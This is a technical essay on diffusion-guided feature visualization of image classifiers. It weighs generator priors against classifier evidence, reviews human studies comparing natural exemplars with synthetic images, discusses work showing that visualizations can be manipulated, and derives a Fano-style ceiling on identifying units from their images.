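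A diffusion model usually gives pictures outside its range an extremely low probability, and guidance has to compensate. Suppose a tennis ball appears in one in a thousand samples from the ImageNet model and one in ten billion from the face model, and a unit outputs 1 for a ball and 0 otherwise. With an ideal sampler and β = 15, 99.97% of the ImageNet model's pictures would contain a ball, compared with 0.03% of the face model's. The face model would need a β of about 23 for half its pictures to contain a ball. With EnergyDPS it would probably need more, because that sampler guides too weakly while the subject is still undecided.

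When a pattern is missing from the visualizations, the unit may ignore it or the generator may be unable to draw it. One way to find out is to add moderate noise to the unit's natural exemplars and have the generator remove it without guidance. If the unit's activation falls from 15 on the original photographs to 2 on the denoised ones, the generator has trouble preserving what the unit responds to. A second generator with a wider range should preserve more of it.

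A method may also be unable to reach everything its generator can draw. On feature 9863, whose pictures suggest wings, Zhou and colleagues got an activation of 1.4 from DEXTER and about 15 from the other methods. DiffExplainer, which also steers Stable Diffusion through prompts, reached 16.53, so Stable Diffusion can draw pictures that activate the feature strongly. DEXTER probably fell short because it can only use real words, or because its optimization, which Zhou and colleagues describe as unstable, failed. The comparison covers one DINOv3 feature and was run by researchers with a competing method, while DEXTER's own experiments use classifiers.

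### Does DiffExplainer escape its generator?

Pennisi and colleagues visualized CaffeNet classes with both DiffExplainer and the 2016 generator from Nguyen and colleagues. For "bee", the older generator drew bees and DiffExplainer drew flowers. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer drew dogs, snow and trees without a sled, and for "ostrich" it emphasized the legs. Pennisi and colleagues use these examples to object that the older generator's pictures inherently reflect its training data and not the features the classifier uses.

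The same objection applies to Stable Diffusion, which also learned from a dataset, though a much larger one. Photographs of bees often include flowers, so the flowers could come from the generator. The best evidence for the classifier's influence is that the bee is missing, since a generator that only reproduced typical bee pictures would usually include one. If CaffeNet confidently labels a picture of flowers "bee", that reveals something about CaffeNet even if the generator supplied the flowers.

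Pennisi and colleagues don't give class scores for these pictures or repeat the experiment with a different diffusion model. They also don't establish that the older pictures were misleading, because CaffeNet may respond to bees even more strongly than to flowers. Scoring both sets with CaffeNet, along with real photographs of flowers without bees, would show what each set reveals about CaffeNet. The wording of the prompt also affects the pictures. DiffExplainer produced textures when the prompt began with "A texture of" and shapes when it began with "A shape of".

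An experiment with a known answer gives stronger support. DiffExplainer trained a classifier to estimate age from faces, using data in which each age group contained a single ethnic group. For example, everyone aged 20 to 29 was East Asian, and everyone aged 60 to 69 was White. The pictures it generated for each age group reflected these pairings. Stable Diffusion is unlikely to have produced these arbitrary pairings by itself, so the prior did not hide the bias in this case. However, the generator could easily draw every face involved, so the test doesn't show what happens with patterns it can't draw.

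### DEXTER's own tests

DEXTER, developed by several of the same researchers, fills in the blanks in a prompt such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___". A trainable vector steers BERT, a language model, towards words whose pictures activate the unit. To test this, the researchers generated 100 pictures from each finished prompt and counted how many an ImageNet classifier assigned to the target class. They used 30 classes. According to earlier annotators, the five most important neurons for 15 of these classes all respond to the object, while those for the other 15 all respond to the background or another incidental cue.

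| Source of the prompt | Object classes | Background classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 86% | 43% |
| ChatGPT description | 79% | 41% |
| DiffExplainer captions | 48% | 33% |
| DEXTER | 88% | 63% |

For object classes, the class name did almost as well as DEXTER, so guidance from the classifier added little. For background classes, optimization added 20 points. This is consistent with the classifier needing evidence beyond the named object, but results varied so much between classes that 15 classes give only a rough estimate.

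In another test, the researchers added a visual cue from DEXTER's written explanation of each class to the class-name prompt. The average success rate rose from 65% to 81%, and the rate for "puck" rose from 0% to 79%. *DEXTER* presents this as evidence that the explanations identify features that the classifier uses. But for some classes, the cue may improve the results by telling the generator which object the name refers to. Stable Diffusion may not draw a hockey puck from the class name "puck" alone, just as the picture that Augustin and colleagues generated for "space bar" showed outer space.

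The researchers also started the optimization from misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final success rate was 76.8%, compared with 75.4% from the normal start. They interpret this as robustness to biases in BERT and Stable Diffusion, but both conditions used the same two models. The test shows that the starting word matters little. Testing the generator's influence would require replacing Stable Diffusion.

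DEXTER's result on the Waterbirds dataset is more convincing. The dataset pairs most waterbirds with water backgrounds and most landbirds with land backgrounds, so a classifier can often choose the right label from the background alone. DEXTER found the words "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. Stable Diffusion can draw birds, but the search returned only backgrounds, which match the known bias. Repeating the search on a classifier trained with balanced backgrounds would test whether the same words appear without that bias.

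### Two parallels from neuroscience

Neuroscientists who use image generators to study brains have a similar problem. In a *Nature Neuroscience* paper, Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce let neurons in the visual system shape the images a generator produces. Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* explains that researchers who choose the pictures themselves may miss the patterns to which neurons respond most strongly. A generator avoids this problem, but it can only produce images within its own range. The paper's title mentions both objects and textures, and comparing an object generator with a texture generator on the same neuron would be the biological version of replacing the prior. The Gazette article doesn't say which generators Wang and Ponce used, so it's unclear from the article whether they made this comparison.

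The other parallel shows that realistic pictures can be inaccurate. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined methods that try to use a brain scan to recreate the picture a person is viewing. These methods translate the scan into features that condition a text-to-image diffusion model. Two of them worked well on the dataset their developers used, in which the training and test pictures overlapped in content. On a dataset that avoids this overlap, they still produced realistic pictures, but much less accurate ones. Even when people had viewed simple geometric shapes, the methods returned realistic scenes that looked quite different. An older method, which optimizes an image to match features decoded from the scan, gave faithful results on both datasets.

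Shirakawa and colleagues then removed the information about the pictures from the brain data by shuffling the values of each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, independently across the test images. As in one of the original studies, they generated five pictures per scan and kept the one most similar to the picture the person had actually seen, and the selected pictures still looked convincing.

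Brain decoding learns a mapping from scans to features, while guided visualization uses a unit's gradient, so the brain-decoding results don't transfer directly. The selection step could still mislead in the same way. If a researcher generates five pictures for a unit and keeps the one closest to its natural exemplars, a lucky match can make it look as if the generator recovered the unit's preference. Repeating the generation and selection with the sham gradients described earlier would show how often that happens.

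## Do guided images explain a unit better than natural images do?

It is fairer to compare guided and natural images by how well they help people predict a unit's response to a picture they haven't seen than by how closely they resemble the unit's natural exemplars. Researchers often judge visualizations by resemblance, but the exemplars would always score highest on that measure, so there would be no reason to generate images.

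Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this question experimentally in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for one channel of InceptionV1, nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They also saw two new photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low one, and had to pick the one that activated the channel more. Guessing would be right half the time. The references were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. A control condition had no references.

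In the main experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to half the time with no references. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. The gap remained when participants saw only one reference image (73% with a photograph, about 65% with a synthetic image), when experts took the test, and when the researchers used channels they had picked for being easy to interpret.

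The photographs have an advantage because the test pictures are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural inputs. That is reasonable, but the test can't measure whether a method reveals patterns that no photograph contains. The researchers also chose the easiest possible pairs, so their accuracies are closer to an upper limit than to everyday performance.

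Participants can also answer the prediction test correctly while making one of the errors that a strong prior encourages. Suppose a participant sees beach pictures for the invented sand channel and decides that it detects palm trees. Of the two new photographs, the one with the high activation is probably a beach, and the other might be a kitchen. The participant picks the beach, which is the correct answer, despite being wrong about what the channel detects.

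### Hiding part of the photograph

A year later, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, ran a test in which this error leads to wrong answers. They took photographs that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, placing a 90 × 90 pixel square where it lowers the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who thought the channel responded to palm trees would pick the copy with the palm visible and the sand covered, and would be wrong.

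Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference or none. Without references, people were right 60% of the time, probably because guessing that the main object matters is often right. Synthetic images raised this to 67%. Natural exemplars, a mixture of both kinds, and exemplars blurred everywhere except at the most important patch all gave 66% or 67%. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. A simple rule, keeping the most prominent object visible, reached 63% with no references.

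The photographs' lead of ten points or more had disappeared. The online setting doesn't explain this, because Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier test on the same platform and again found that photographs helped more. The lead probably disappeared because exemplars teach people what kind of scene goes with a channel, which is enough to tell a beach from a kitchen but not to tell which part of the beach matters. The synthetic images did no better, although they were supposed to isolate the cause of an activation.

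Both experiments used images made with Olah and colleagues' method, which relies on hand-designed constraints and has no trained generator. The results show that natural exemplars are a hard baseline to beat for predicting activations, and that neither kind of image explains well what causes a unit to activate. They don't show how well diffusion-guided images would do.

### Different routes through the network

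A synthetic image can also strongly activate a unit through a path in the network that photographs don't use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that this is possible by deliberately building networks that work this way. They added a small detector to InceptionV1 that tells photographs from feature visualizations with 99.5% accuracy and switches what a unit responds to. One unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but it responds to donuts while a visualization is being generated, so its feature visualization shows a donut. Doing this to the whole last layer reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

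They also manipulated the visualizations of a ResNet-50 without using a detector. They added units that are inactive on every photograph and take over only when the activation exceeds any value a photograph produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

The ResNet trick would work less well against diffusion guidance than against the older methods. Zhou and colleagues target the activation that a feature's top four ImageNet images reach, so their pictures would mostly stay below the level at which the hidden units switch on. The detector is more likely to work. Finished guided pictures look like photographs, but during the early steps the network receives a blurred average image, which a detector could easily learn to recognize.

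Ordinary networks contain no such switches, so Geirhos and colleagues devised a check that works without them. They used the class outputs of an unmodified InceptionV1, because we know what a "cat" output should respond to. For each layer, they used a rank correlation to measure how similarly two images activate the layer's units. They scaled this so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two-thirds of the network, the visualizations scored about 0, meaning they resembled photographs of their own class no more than photographs of other classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

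They conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images. They concede that differences in the earliest layers could be harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat differ in texture too. But the mismatch extends into layers that Olah and colleagues describe as detecting parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should match a photograph of one.

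The paper also proves a limit on how well a unit's most and least activating images can predict its other responses. Someone who knows only the unit's highest and lowest activations can guess the midpoint for every new input and never be wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, also having the two images that produce those activations does not guarantee a smaller error. For instance, two channels could both reach their maximum of 15 on the same beach and their minimum of 0 on the same dark room, while one outputs 14 for gravel and the other outputs 1. Their visualizations would be identical, so no way of interpreting them could predict both channels' responses to gravel.

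This is a worst-case result covering every possible input, including coloured static. Natural exemplars have the same weakness, because a few photographs with their activations don't determine what a network does on other inputs. Guided images at several activation levels give more information than images at the two extremes, but they still cover only a finite number of inputs. People still often predict correctly (92% in the prediction test), because real channels don't behave like worst cases. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore, not to confirm.

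### Would a diffusion prior repair the route?

Guided images might explain a unit better than natural images do, at least partly because a generator trained on photographs keeps the picture close to what the network saw in training. The nearest evidence comes from Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), whose method *CoSy* scores written descriptions of neurons. As a preliminary check, they used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 50 pictures for each of 50 ImageNet classes and fed them to four classifiers, including one with the InceptionV1 architecture. They compared the activation of the matching class output on these pictures with its activation on real photographs. The median activation was slightly higher for the generated pictures, but the difference was small compared with the spread, and the two sets of activations overlapped strongly for the one output they plotted.

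This result is limited as evidence about guidance for two reasons. First, it covers only the final outputs, and the network also processed the older synthetic images more like natural ones near its last layers. Second, Kopf and colleagues steered the generator with text alone, so no gradient from the classifier could add the invisible detail that can raise an activation by itself.

Geirhos and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run their check on it, but a search of preprints found no case of this for diffusion-guided images. The check would need one extra control, pictures from the same generator with the classifier's signal off and only the class name as a prompt. If the prompted pictures scored 0.9 in some middle layer and the guided ones scored 0.7, guidance would have made the classifier process the pictures less like natural images, even though 0.7 looks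 good by itself.

The control also matters because the prompted pictures would probably pass the check easily, even though they contain no information from the classifier under study. A generator that made no use of the classifier would pass too, as long as it drew the right subject. So a stronger prior makes a method do better on this check while increasing the risk that the prior dominates.

The theory of the tilted distribution also suggests that ideal guided pictures should help people about as much as real exemplars do, with an advantage mainly where photographs are scarce. If the generator had learned the distribution of photographs perfectly, ideally guided pictures with an activation of 15 would be statistically identical to new photographs with an activation of 15, and palm trees would appear equally often in both. Each guided picture would then be equivalent to an exemplar from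 a much larger dataset.

### People rate the pictures

The most direct human evidence on diffusion guidance comes from a pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, which used the same 100 randomly chosen DINOv3 features as their image-quality scores. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, saw four images for each feature and method without being told the method. They wrote a short description of what the images had in common and scored the set from 1 to 4, with higher scores for a clearer shared concept and more informative images.

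| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score from people | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Mean score from GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Mean score from Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Variance of descriptions | 0.2917 | 0.2643 | 0.2505 |

Human raters scored EnergyDPS about a full point above the next-best method, and both AI models also ranked it first. These ratings are more informative than the automatic quality scores, which don't test whether four pictures share a concept. The last row shows how much the raters disagreed, calculated as the variance of the descriptions' CLIP embeddings, with more weight given to sets with higher scores. EnergyDPS was only about 5% better than DiffExplainer on this measure.

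The raters judged clarity but could not check whether a description was true of the network. If the generator puts a palm tree in every beach picture, the set becomes clearer and the raters agree more closely on "tropical beach", even though the description becomes less accurate. A prediction test would expose some of these errors, and an occlusion test would expose more.

The study also didn't include ratings of natural exemplars, although the paper shows each feature's top four ImageNet images next to the generated pictures. Rating them would have added one set of four images per feature. Without those ratings, we can't tell whether 2.92 is better or worse than the score natural images would get.

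Other recent studies also don't test whether people understand a unit better from guided images than from natural ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an occlusion-style study of MACO in which 191 participants were divided among Olah and colleagues' images, two versions of MACO and a condition without visualizations. No group saw natural exemplars. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people how well a visualization of a hidden neuron matched the photograph crops that activate it most. Their own method, *VITAL*, beat MACO, but the question favoured it because *VITAL* builds its pictures by matching the network's response to the same kind of crop. Participants also labelled class visualizations without any hints, a fairer task, and *VITAL* won there too. Szokalski and Modrzejewski set their visualizations next to dataset examples but compared them only by eye, noting that researchers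 have no accepted measure of human interpretability.

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compared diffusion-guided images with natural exemplars in the same prediction test. Each participant in the occlusion study saw only one kind of reference, so researchers could add a new group to the existing data without repeating the old trials. The new group would need 162 pictures, nine for each of 18 channels, which would take a little over four hours to generate at the speed of EnergyDPS. The most interesting result would be if guided pictures matched exemplars on the prediction test but did worse on the occlusion test, because that would suggest that viewers were mistaking the generator's additions for the evidence.

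### What natural exemplars get wrong

Photographs differ from each other in many ways at once, so the content they share isn't necessarily what the unit detects. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of dog eyes, which nearly always appear with dog faces. Görgün and colleagues examined photographs that activate an ear detector in a ResNet50. Two channels earlier in the network were highly active, one on the ears and the other on the background. They traced the detector's activation back through the layers using layer-wise relevance propagation and found that only the ear channel contributed to it.

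Guided images have the same problem, because the generator learned from photographs in which eyes and faces occur together. But a generator can also make pairs of images that differ in only one respect, which datasets almost never contain. When Augustin and colleagues raised and lowered the sand neuron's activation from one starting photograph, the crab stayed while the sand appeared and disappeared. Such pairs seem better suited to the occlusion test than exemplars or separate guided images, and they could form another group in the same experiment.

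A dataset is also finite, so it may contain no example of a rare feature. The ImageNet validation set, which supplied the photographs for the prediction test, has 50,000 images. If a feature appears in one photograph out of 100,000, the chance that the set has no example is about 61%. Zhou and colleagues point out that reweighting a dataset by exp(β·s), instead of keeping the top few images, has the same limit. At β = 3, a photograph with an activation of 16 gets about 400 times the weight of one with an activation of 14, so the same few pictures are selected repeatedly. A generator can produce as many new pictures as the researcher wants, though it may draw a feature badly if it saw only a handful of examples in training.

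For common features, photographs from a large dataset often do better than synthetic images. Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images of 90 hidden neurons in a ResNet50 with the 50 ImageNet photographs that activate each neuron most. A MACO image activated its neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen one of these photographs only 26% of the time, and an image from Olah and colleagues' method did so 31% of the time. The researchers' own method, *VITAL*, reached 56%. The comparison doesn't include a diffusion method, and it comes from researchers with a competing method, but it undercuts the common assumption that synthesis reliably finds stronger activations than photographs do.

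Images that activate a neuron most strongly can also mislead. Kopf and colleagues object to studies that ask people to describe a neuron's top images and then treat the description as the truth, because those images come only from the far tail of its activations. Borowski and colleagues raise the same worry about synthetic images, which may never show a feature that produces 70% of the maximum activation. Photographs have the advantage here because a researcher can pull them from any activation level with no extra work, while a generator needs a new run for each level. However, Geirhos and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that people can manipulate exemplars too, and warn that even a combination of photographs and visualizations may be unreliable.

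### Photographs as a test of generated findings

Augustin and colleagues use both kinds of image. They find candidates with guidance, then check them by searching for real photographs, such as those of stone bridges. They argue that a classifier's confident mistakes often involve images that no available dataset contains and that nobody would think to describe in a prompt.

Augustin and colleagues also found an error in the "waffle iron" output of the CLIP-based classifier. Optimization produced a picture of plain waffles, which this classifier confidently called a waffle iron and an ordinary ImageNet classifier did not. ImageNet has no class for waffles, and its best exemplars for this output are probably photographs of waffle irons, so looking at them would have made the classifier seem correct. They then searched the LAION-5B collection for "an image of waffle", and the classifier made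 the same error on real photographs of waffles. They suspect the text side of CLIP is responsible, because a picture of one part of the class name is enough to match the whole name.

Stable Diffusion may have added details to the generated waffles, but it had no influence on the real photographs, which other people took. These photographs are weaker evidence of how widespread the error is, because the researchers displayed ones that show it. This CLIP model also learned from LAION-2B, which is part of LAION-5B, so it may have seen some of the photographs in training.

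A class output is easier to check, because everyone can tell a waffle from a waffle iron. For a hidden unit, the researcher has to test the description itself, using photographs that separate the things the generator tends to draw together. For the sand channel, these would show sand with palm trees, sand alone, palm trees alone, and neither. If the average activations are 12, 11, 1 and 0.5, respectively, the generator added the palm trees. If palm trees alone average 9, the channel responds to them too.

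Generating the four groups of images would be quicker than finding them. *CoSy* generates images of a proposed description and checks whether they activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do. But if the generator put sand under every palm tree, "palm trees" would look like a good description of the sand channel, which is the error the test was meant to catch. The images of palm trees without sand have to be real photographs, or at least pictures that someone has checked for sand.

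## Do images for different units of a large classifier stay distinguishable?

A picture of sand is weak evidence about what a unit detects if fifty other units in the same layer produce similar pictures. The last hidden layer of a ResNet50 has 2,048 channels, and someone who visualizes all of them wants pictures that distinguish them. If the shared generator determines most of what appears in the pictures, those made for different units should look alike. Comparing pictures across units therefore tests for prior dominance without first deciding what each unit detects.

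To test whether images for different units are distinguishable, a researcher shows a judge unlabeled images made for one unit and asks the judge to pick that unit from a list. Identification accuracy is the share of correct picks. A judge who guesses at random among 2,048 units is right about once in 2,000 tries.

One way to test whether an image can be matched to its unit is to run it through the network and check whether that unit responds most strongly. People can also do the matching, but hidden units have no names, so people need examples to compare the images with. They can be shown the guided images next to ten sets of natural exemplars, one of them from the right unit, and asked which set matches. The difficulty depends on the nine wrong sets. If these come from random units, the choice may be between beaches, kitchens and dogs, and almost any visualization method will pass. The test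 is harder when they come from the nine units whose responses are most similar to the right unit's, because a person may then have to notice, for example, that the unit responds more to sand than to gravel.

People could also sort new guided pictures into sets of other guided pictures, one set per unit. This tests whether the units' pictures differ, but not whether they are accurate. All units have to use the same seeds, because otherwise viewers could recognize a unit by the layouts its seeds produce.

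The network can use detail that people don't see, so it may identify every unit correctly from pictures that all look like the same beach to a person. Either the network's result or the person's would be misleading alone, so both are needed.

### The cross-activation table

The network's responses form a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the average activation of unit j on the images made for unit i. The diagonal holds the achieved activations that researchers already report. The off-diagonal entries show how strongly each unit's images activate the other units.

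Raw activations aren't comparable across columns, because one unit may reach 15 on its best photographs and another only 2. A simple fix is to divide each column by the unit's average activation on its own best photographs, so that 100% means the image matches that average. Here is an invented example with the sand channel and two neighbours.

| Images | Sand unit | Gravel unit | Palm unit |
|---|---|---|---|
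| Guided towards sand | 100% | 70% | 55% |
| Guided towards gravel | 60% | 95% | 5% |
| Guided towards palm | 40% | 20% | 105% |
| Natural exemplars of sand | 100% | 70% | 15% |

The largest entry in every guided row is on the diagonal, so the network matches the guided pictures for all three units to the correct unit. The gravel unit responds at 70% to both guided sand pictures and real photographs of sand, so that overlap comes from the network. The palm unit responds at 55% to guided sand pictures but at 15% to the photographs, which suggests that the generator draws palm trees with sand more often than the dataset shows them together. Here the network's other units detect what the generator added, without anyone having to label the pictures.

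Adding a row of unguided samples helps separate the effects of the generator from those of guidance. Some units may respond to everything the generator makes, for instance because its pictures are slightly smoother than photographs, and these units will have high entries in every row. If a unit's column is high in the guided rows but low in the unguided one, the unit is probably responding to something that guidance adds to all pictures, whichever unit it targets.

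A method's objective also affects the table. Augustin and colleagues maximize one neuron and ignore the others, so neighbouring neurons can rise too. Some older methods maximize the chosen unit relative to the rest of its layer, and maximizing the logarithm of a class probability has the same effect for class outputs. These objectives should improve identification, but the images then show what separates a unit from its neighbours, which is not quite the same as what activates it. For the sand channel, the image might show unusually fine, pale sand that no gravel unit would respond to, even though ordinary sand activates the channel just as well.

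### A ceiling on identification

The nats that guidance contributes put a ceiling on identification accuracy. The argument below is a derivation from standard inequalities, not a published measurement.

Pick one of K units at random, call it U, and generate one image X for it. The mutual information I(U;X) is the amount, in nats, by which seeing the image reduces a judge's uncertainty about which unit it was. Write q_u for the distribution of images guided towards unit u, and q̄ for the average of these distributions over all K units. Then:

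I(U;X) = average over u of KL(q_u‖q̄)

average over u of KL(q_u‖p) = I(U;X) + KL(q̄‖p)

The second line follows from splitting log(q_u/p) into log(q_u/q̄) + log(q̄/p) and averaging. A KL divergence is never negative, so the information an image carries about its unit is at most the mean KL divergence of the guided images from the prior. The two are equal only if the units' images, pooled together, have the same distribution as unguided samples.

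Fano's inequality turns information into accuracy. Before seeing anything, the judge is uncertain by log K nats. Afterwards log K − I(U;X) nats remain, and they can come from only two places. The judge may not know whether the guess is right, which accounts for at most log 2. If the guess is wrong, the judge doesn't know which other unit is the right one, which accounts for at most log K. So:

log K − I(U;X) ≤ log 2 + (1 − accuracy) · log K

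accuracy ≤ (I(U;X) + log 2) / log K

With K = 2,048 units, log K is 7.62. If guidance contributes 2 nats of information about the unit to each image, a person or machine can identify the correct unit from one image at most (2 + 0.69)/7.62, or about 35%, of the time. Together, n images drawn independently for the same unit provide at most 2n nats.

| Independent images per unit | Most information (nats) | Ceiling on accuracy |
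|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 35% |
| 2 | 4 | 62% |
| 3 | 6 | 88% |
| 4 | 8 | no limit |

Four independent images can carry 8 nats, more than the 7.62 that identification requires, so the inequality no longer rules out identification. This gives some reason for the common practice of showing four images per unit. Four copies of one image still carry at most 2 nats, and four near-copies, produced when strong guidance reduces variety, carry little more.

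The size of the network matters surprisingly little. Going from 2,048 units to 100,000 lowers the ceiling for one image from 35% to 23%, and it takes six images instead of four to remove the ceiling. Having too few nats of information doesn't by itself explain why large networks are hard to visualize.

An accuracy below the ceiling may still be unreachable. Suppose the 2,048 units form 128 groups of 16, and all the units in a group respond to the same thing. Perfect pictures would identify the group every time but the unit only one time in 16, so accuracy would be about 6%, even though the pictures carry 4.9 nats and the ceiling is above 70%. The low accuracy would come from the network having 16 copies of each detector, not from the generator. Scoring the judge on whether the right unit is among its top 16 choices would show this redundancy.

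Changes shared by all units also use up nats without helping to tell the units apart. If guidance towards every unit adds the same faint texture, the pooled images differ from unguided samples, and KL(q̄‖p) is above zero. If the texture accounts for 1 of the 2 nats, only 1 nat is left to distinguish units, and the ceiling on accuracy in identifying the unit from one image falls to 22%.

The inequality can also be used in reverse, to get a lower bound on KL divergence from a judge's accuracy. If a judge picks the right unit out of 2,048 from a single image 60% of the time, the images must carry at least 0.6 × 7.62 − 0.69 = 3.9 nats about the unit, so their mean KL divergence from the prior is at least 3.9 nats. This bound doesn't require a value of β or an accurate sampler, and shared texture doesn't inflate it. All 3.9 nats are visible if the judge was a person, but some may be in invisible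 detail if the judge was the network.

With strong guidance, the ceiling is probably not the main obstacle. By the coin-tossing bound, the strongest guidance towards feature 81 in Zhou and colleagues' experiment contributed at least about 7.4 nats. That would allow perfect identification of a feature from one image, among 2,048 features like that one. If people still confused the images, the cause would have to be overlap between the units, shared changes, or scenery that the generator adds to every image.

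### Four kinds of water

The closest thing to a cross-activation table for diffusion-guided images of a classifier covers four neurons. Augustin and colleagues showed how strongly each of the four water neurons in the SE-ResNet-D 152 activated on the images made for the other three. Each neuron activated strongly only for its own type of water.

Similar neurons are a hard test because the subject of an image is not enough to tell them apart. The prompt "water" was the starting point for at least two of the four neurons. A judge who saw only the pictures from that prompt would have had to guess between those two, and a generator that drew its usual water image for both would not have separated them.

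But the experiment covers only four neurons, and the last layer of this type of network has 2,048. A complete table would have about 4.2 million off-diagonal entries, and the experiment fills in 12. Picking the right neuron out of four takes at most 1.4 nats of information, compared with 7.6 for the whole layer. Augustin and colleagues also chose which neurons to display. A fifth water neuron might respond to all four sets of pictures, or an unrelated neuron might respond even more strongly than the intended one.

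The researchers describe two more groups of neurons but report no cross-activations for them. Several neurons seem to respond to red sand, one to piles and another to larger chunks. Another group responds to leaves, with separate neurons for yellow leaves on the ground, dried and withered leaves, and green leaves in bushes. These descriptions are the researchers' own readings of the pictures and look plausible, but the distinction between piles and chunks could be an artifact of using only a few seeds. Feeding the "piles" pictures to the "chunks" neuron and the reverse would take seconds and settle whether the distinction is real.

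The identification test measures whether a picture belongs to its unit rather than another, without measuring how much of the unit's behaviour the picture covers. Because the method aims at one concept per neuron, the pictures for a water neuron that also responds to rippled silk could pass the test perfectly without showing any silk.

### Clear pictures and separate units

Zhou and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen neurons of their DINOv3 network with 100 randomly chosen SAE features, using EnergyDPS for both. GPT-5.4 rated four pictures per unit on the same 1-to-4 scale as in their blinded study. The table counts a unit as clear if it scored above 2.5, meaning 3 or 4 on a whole-number scale.

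| Units | Mean score | Judged clear |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| SAE features | 2.90 | 74% |

A gap of 46 points between groups of 100 is far too large to come from chance in choosing the units. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to superposition, in which a network packs several meanings into each neuron because it has more features to represent than neurons. But they don't report the activations that the neuron images reached, so weaker guidance could account for part of the difference. An AI model was the only judge, and DINOv3 has no class outputs, so the figures may not transfer to a classifier.

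Even if they did, the result would not mean that 74% of the features are distinguishable, because the raters scored each set of four pictures on its own. Four sunny beaches get a 4 even if they were made for the gravel unit. A generator that drew an excellent beach for every unit would earn a perfect score for clarity, but a judge asked to identify the units from its pictures would do no better than chance.

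Conversely, a neuron can get a low score from raters and still be easy to identify from its pictures. Suppose it responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and its four pictures show two of each. A rater looking for one shared concept will rate it poorly. But if no other unit responds to that combination, anyone who knows the neuron's natural exemplars will recognize the set. Some of the 72 "unclear" neurons might be like this.

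For a rough identification test, a second person could read a description that a rater wrote in the blinded study and try to find the matching set of pictures among all 100. An easier check would compare how much descriptions of the same feature vary, which the study reports, with how much descriptions of different features vary. If the two were about the same, the raters would have agreed mostly because they described all the features in similar terms.

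### Evidence without a generator

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found the same advantage for SAE features using real images, so the generator can't be the whole cause. The researchers trained SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers and sampled 640 visualizations per layer from a mixture of SAE features and raw neurons. Each visualization showed the images that activated the unit most, along with the most active patch. Raters who didn't know which kind of unit they were seeing marked each one as interpretable, maybe interpretable, or not interpretable. A second group of 16 people with no background in the field did the same. Both groups found SAE features clearly more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

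The same study describes units that guided pictures could not explain to a viewer, however good the sampler was. One early feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when they line up with the grid of patches into which the transformer cuts the image. Pictures guided towards it would contain corners but would not show the viewer that the grid matters. A person would probably confuse the feature with every other corner detector, although the network would identify it easily.

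Other features respond to position, such as a particular row or column of patches, whatever the image contains. Zhou and colleagues reduce a feature's activations over the grid to one number, which for a pure position detector would be the same for every image. The number's gradient would be zero, so guidance would return unguided samples. The mean KL divergence would also be zero, and no judge could identify the unit. If a viewer noticed a theme shared by four such samples, it would come from the generator.

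Middle layers scored lower than early and late ones. The researchers found features there for things like the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene, which took them a lot of effort to recognize. Diffusion guidance could easily draw a vanishing point, since many photographs contain one. But a viewer shown a road, a corridor and a railway line might label the feature "transport".

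### What happens in larger and newer networks

If prior dominance gets worse as classifiers get larger, identification should get worse too. No published experiment measures identification across classifier sizes with a fixed diffusion generator. The available evidence comes from methods without a generator, and the classifiers compared differ in architecture and training as well as size.

As early as 2021, OpenAI researchers cataloguing the neurons of several CLIP models had difficulty getting feature visualization to work on the largest ones. They couldn't explain why and concentrated on a mid-sized model instead. Their report gives no accuracy figures for the failure, so the cause could be either the networks themselves or settings that researchers had developed on smaller ones.

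The best numbers come from Görgün and colleagues, who in effect tested whether class outputs can be identified from their pictures. They generated pictures for ImageNet classes, fed them back to the network they had visualized, and measured how often the intended class scored highest among the thousand. They also had a separate CLIP model classify the pictures, as a proxy for how recognizable they are to an outsider. The table gives both accuracies for *VITAL* and for MACO, the search over wave phases by Fel and colleagues, along with the CLIP model's accuracy on real photographs.

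| Network | MACO: the network itself | MACO: CLIP | VITAL: the network itself | VITAL: CLIP | Photographs: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 9.2% | 9.3% | 99.9% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ResNet50 | 29.4% | 12.9% | 99.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 66.1% | 7.2% | 100.0% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
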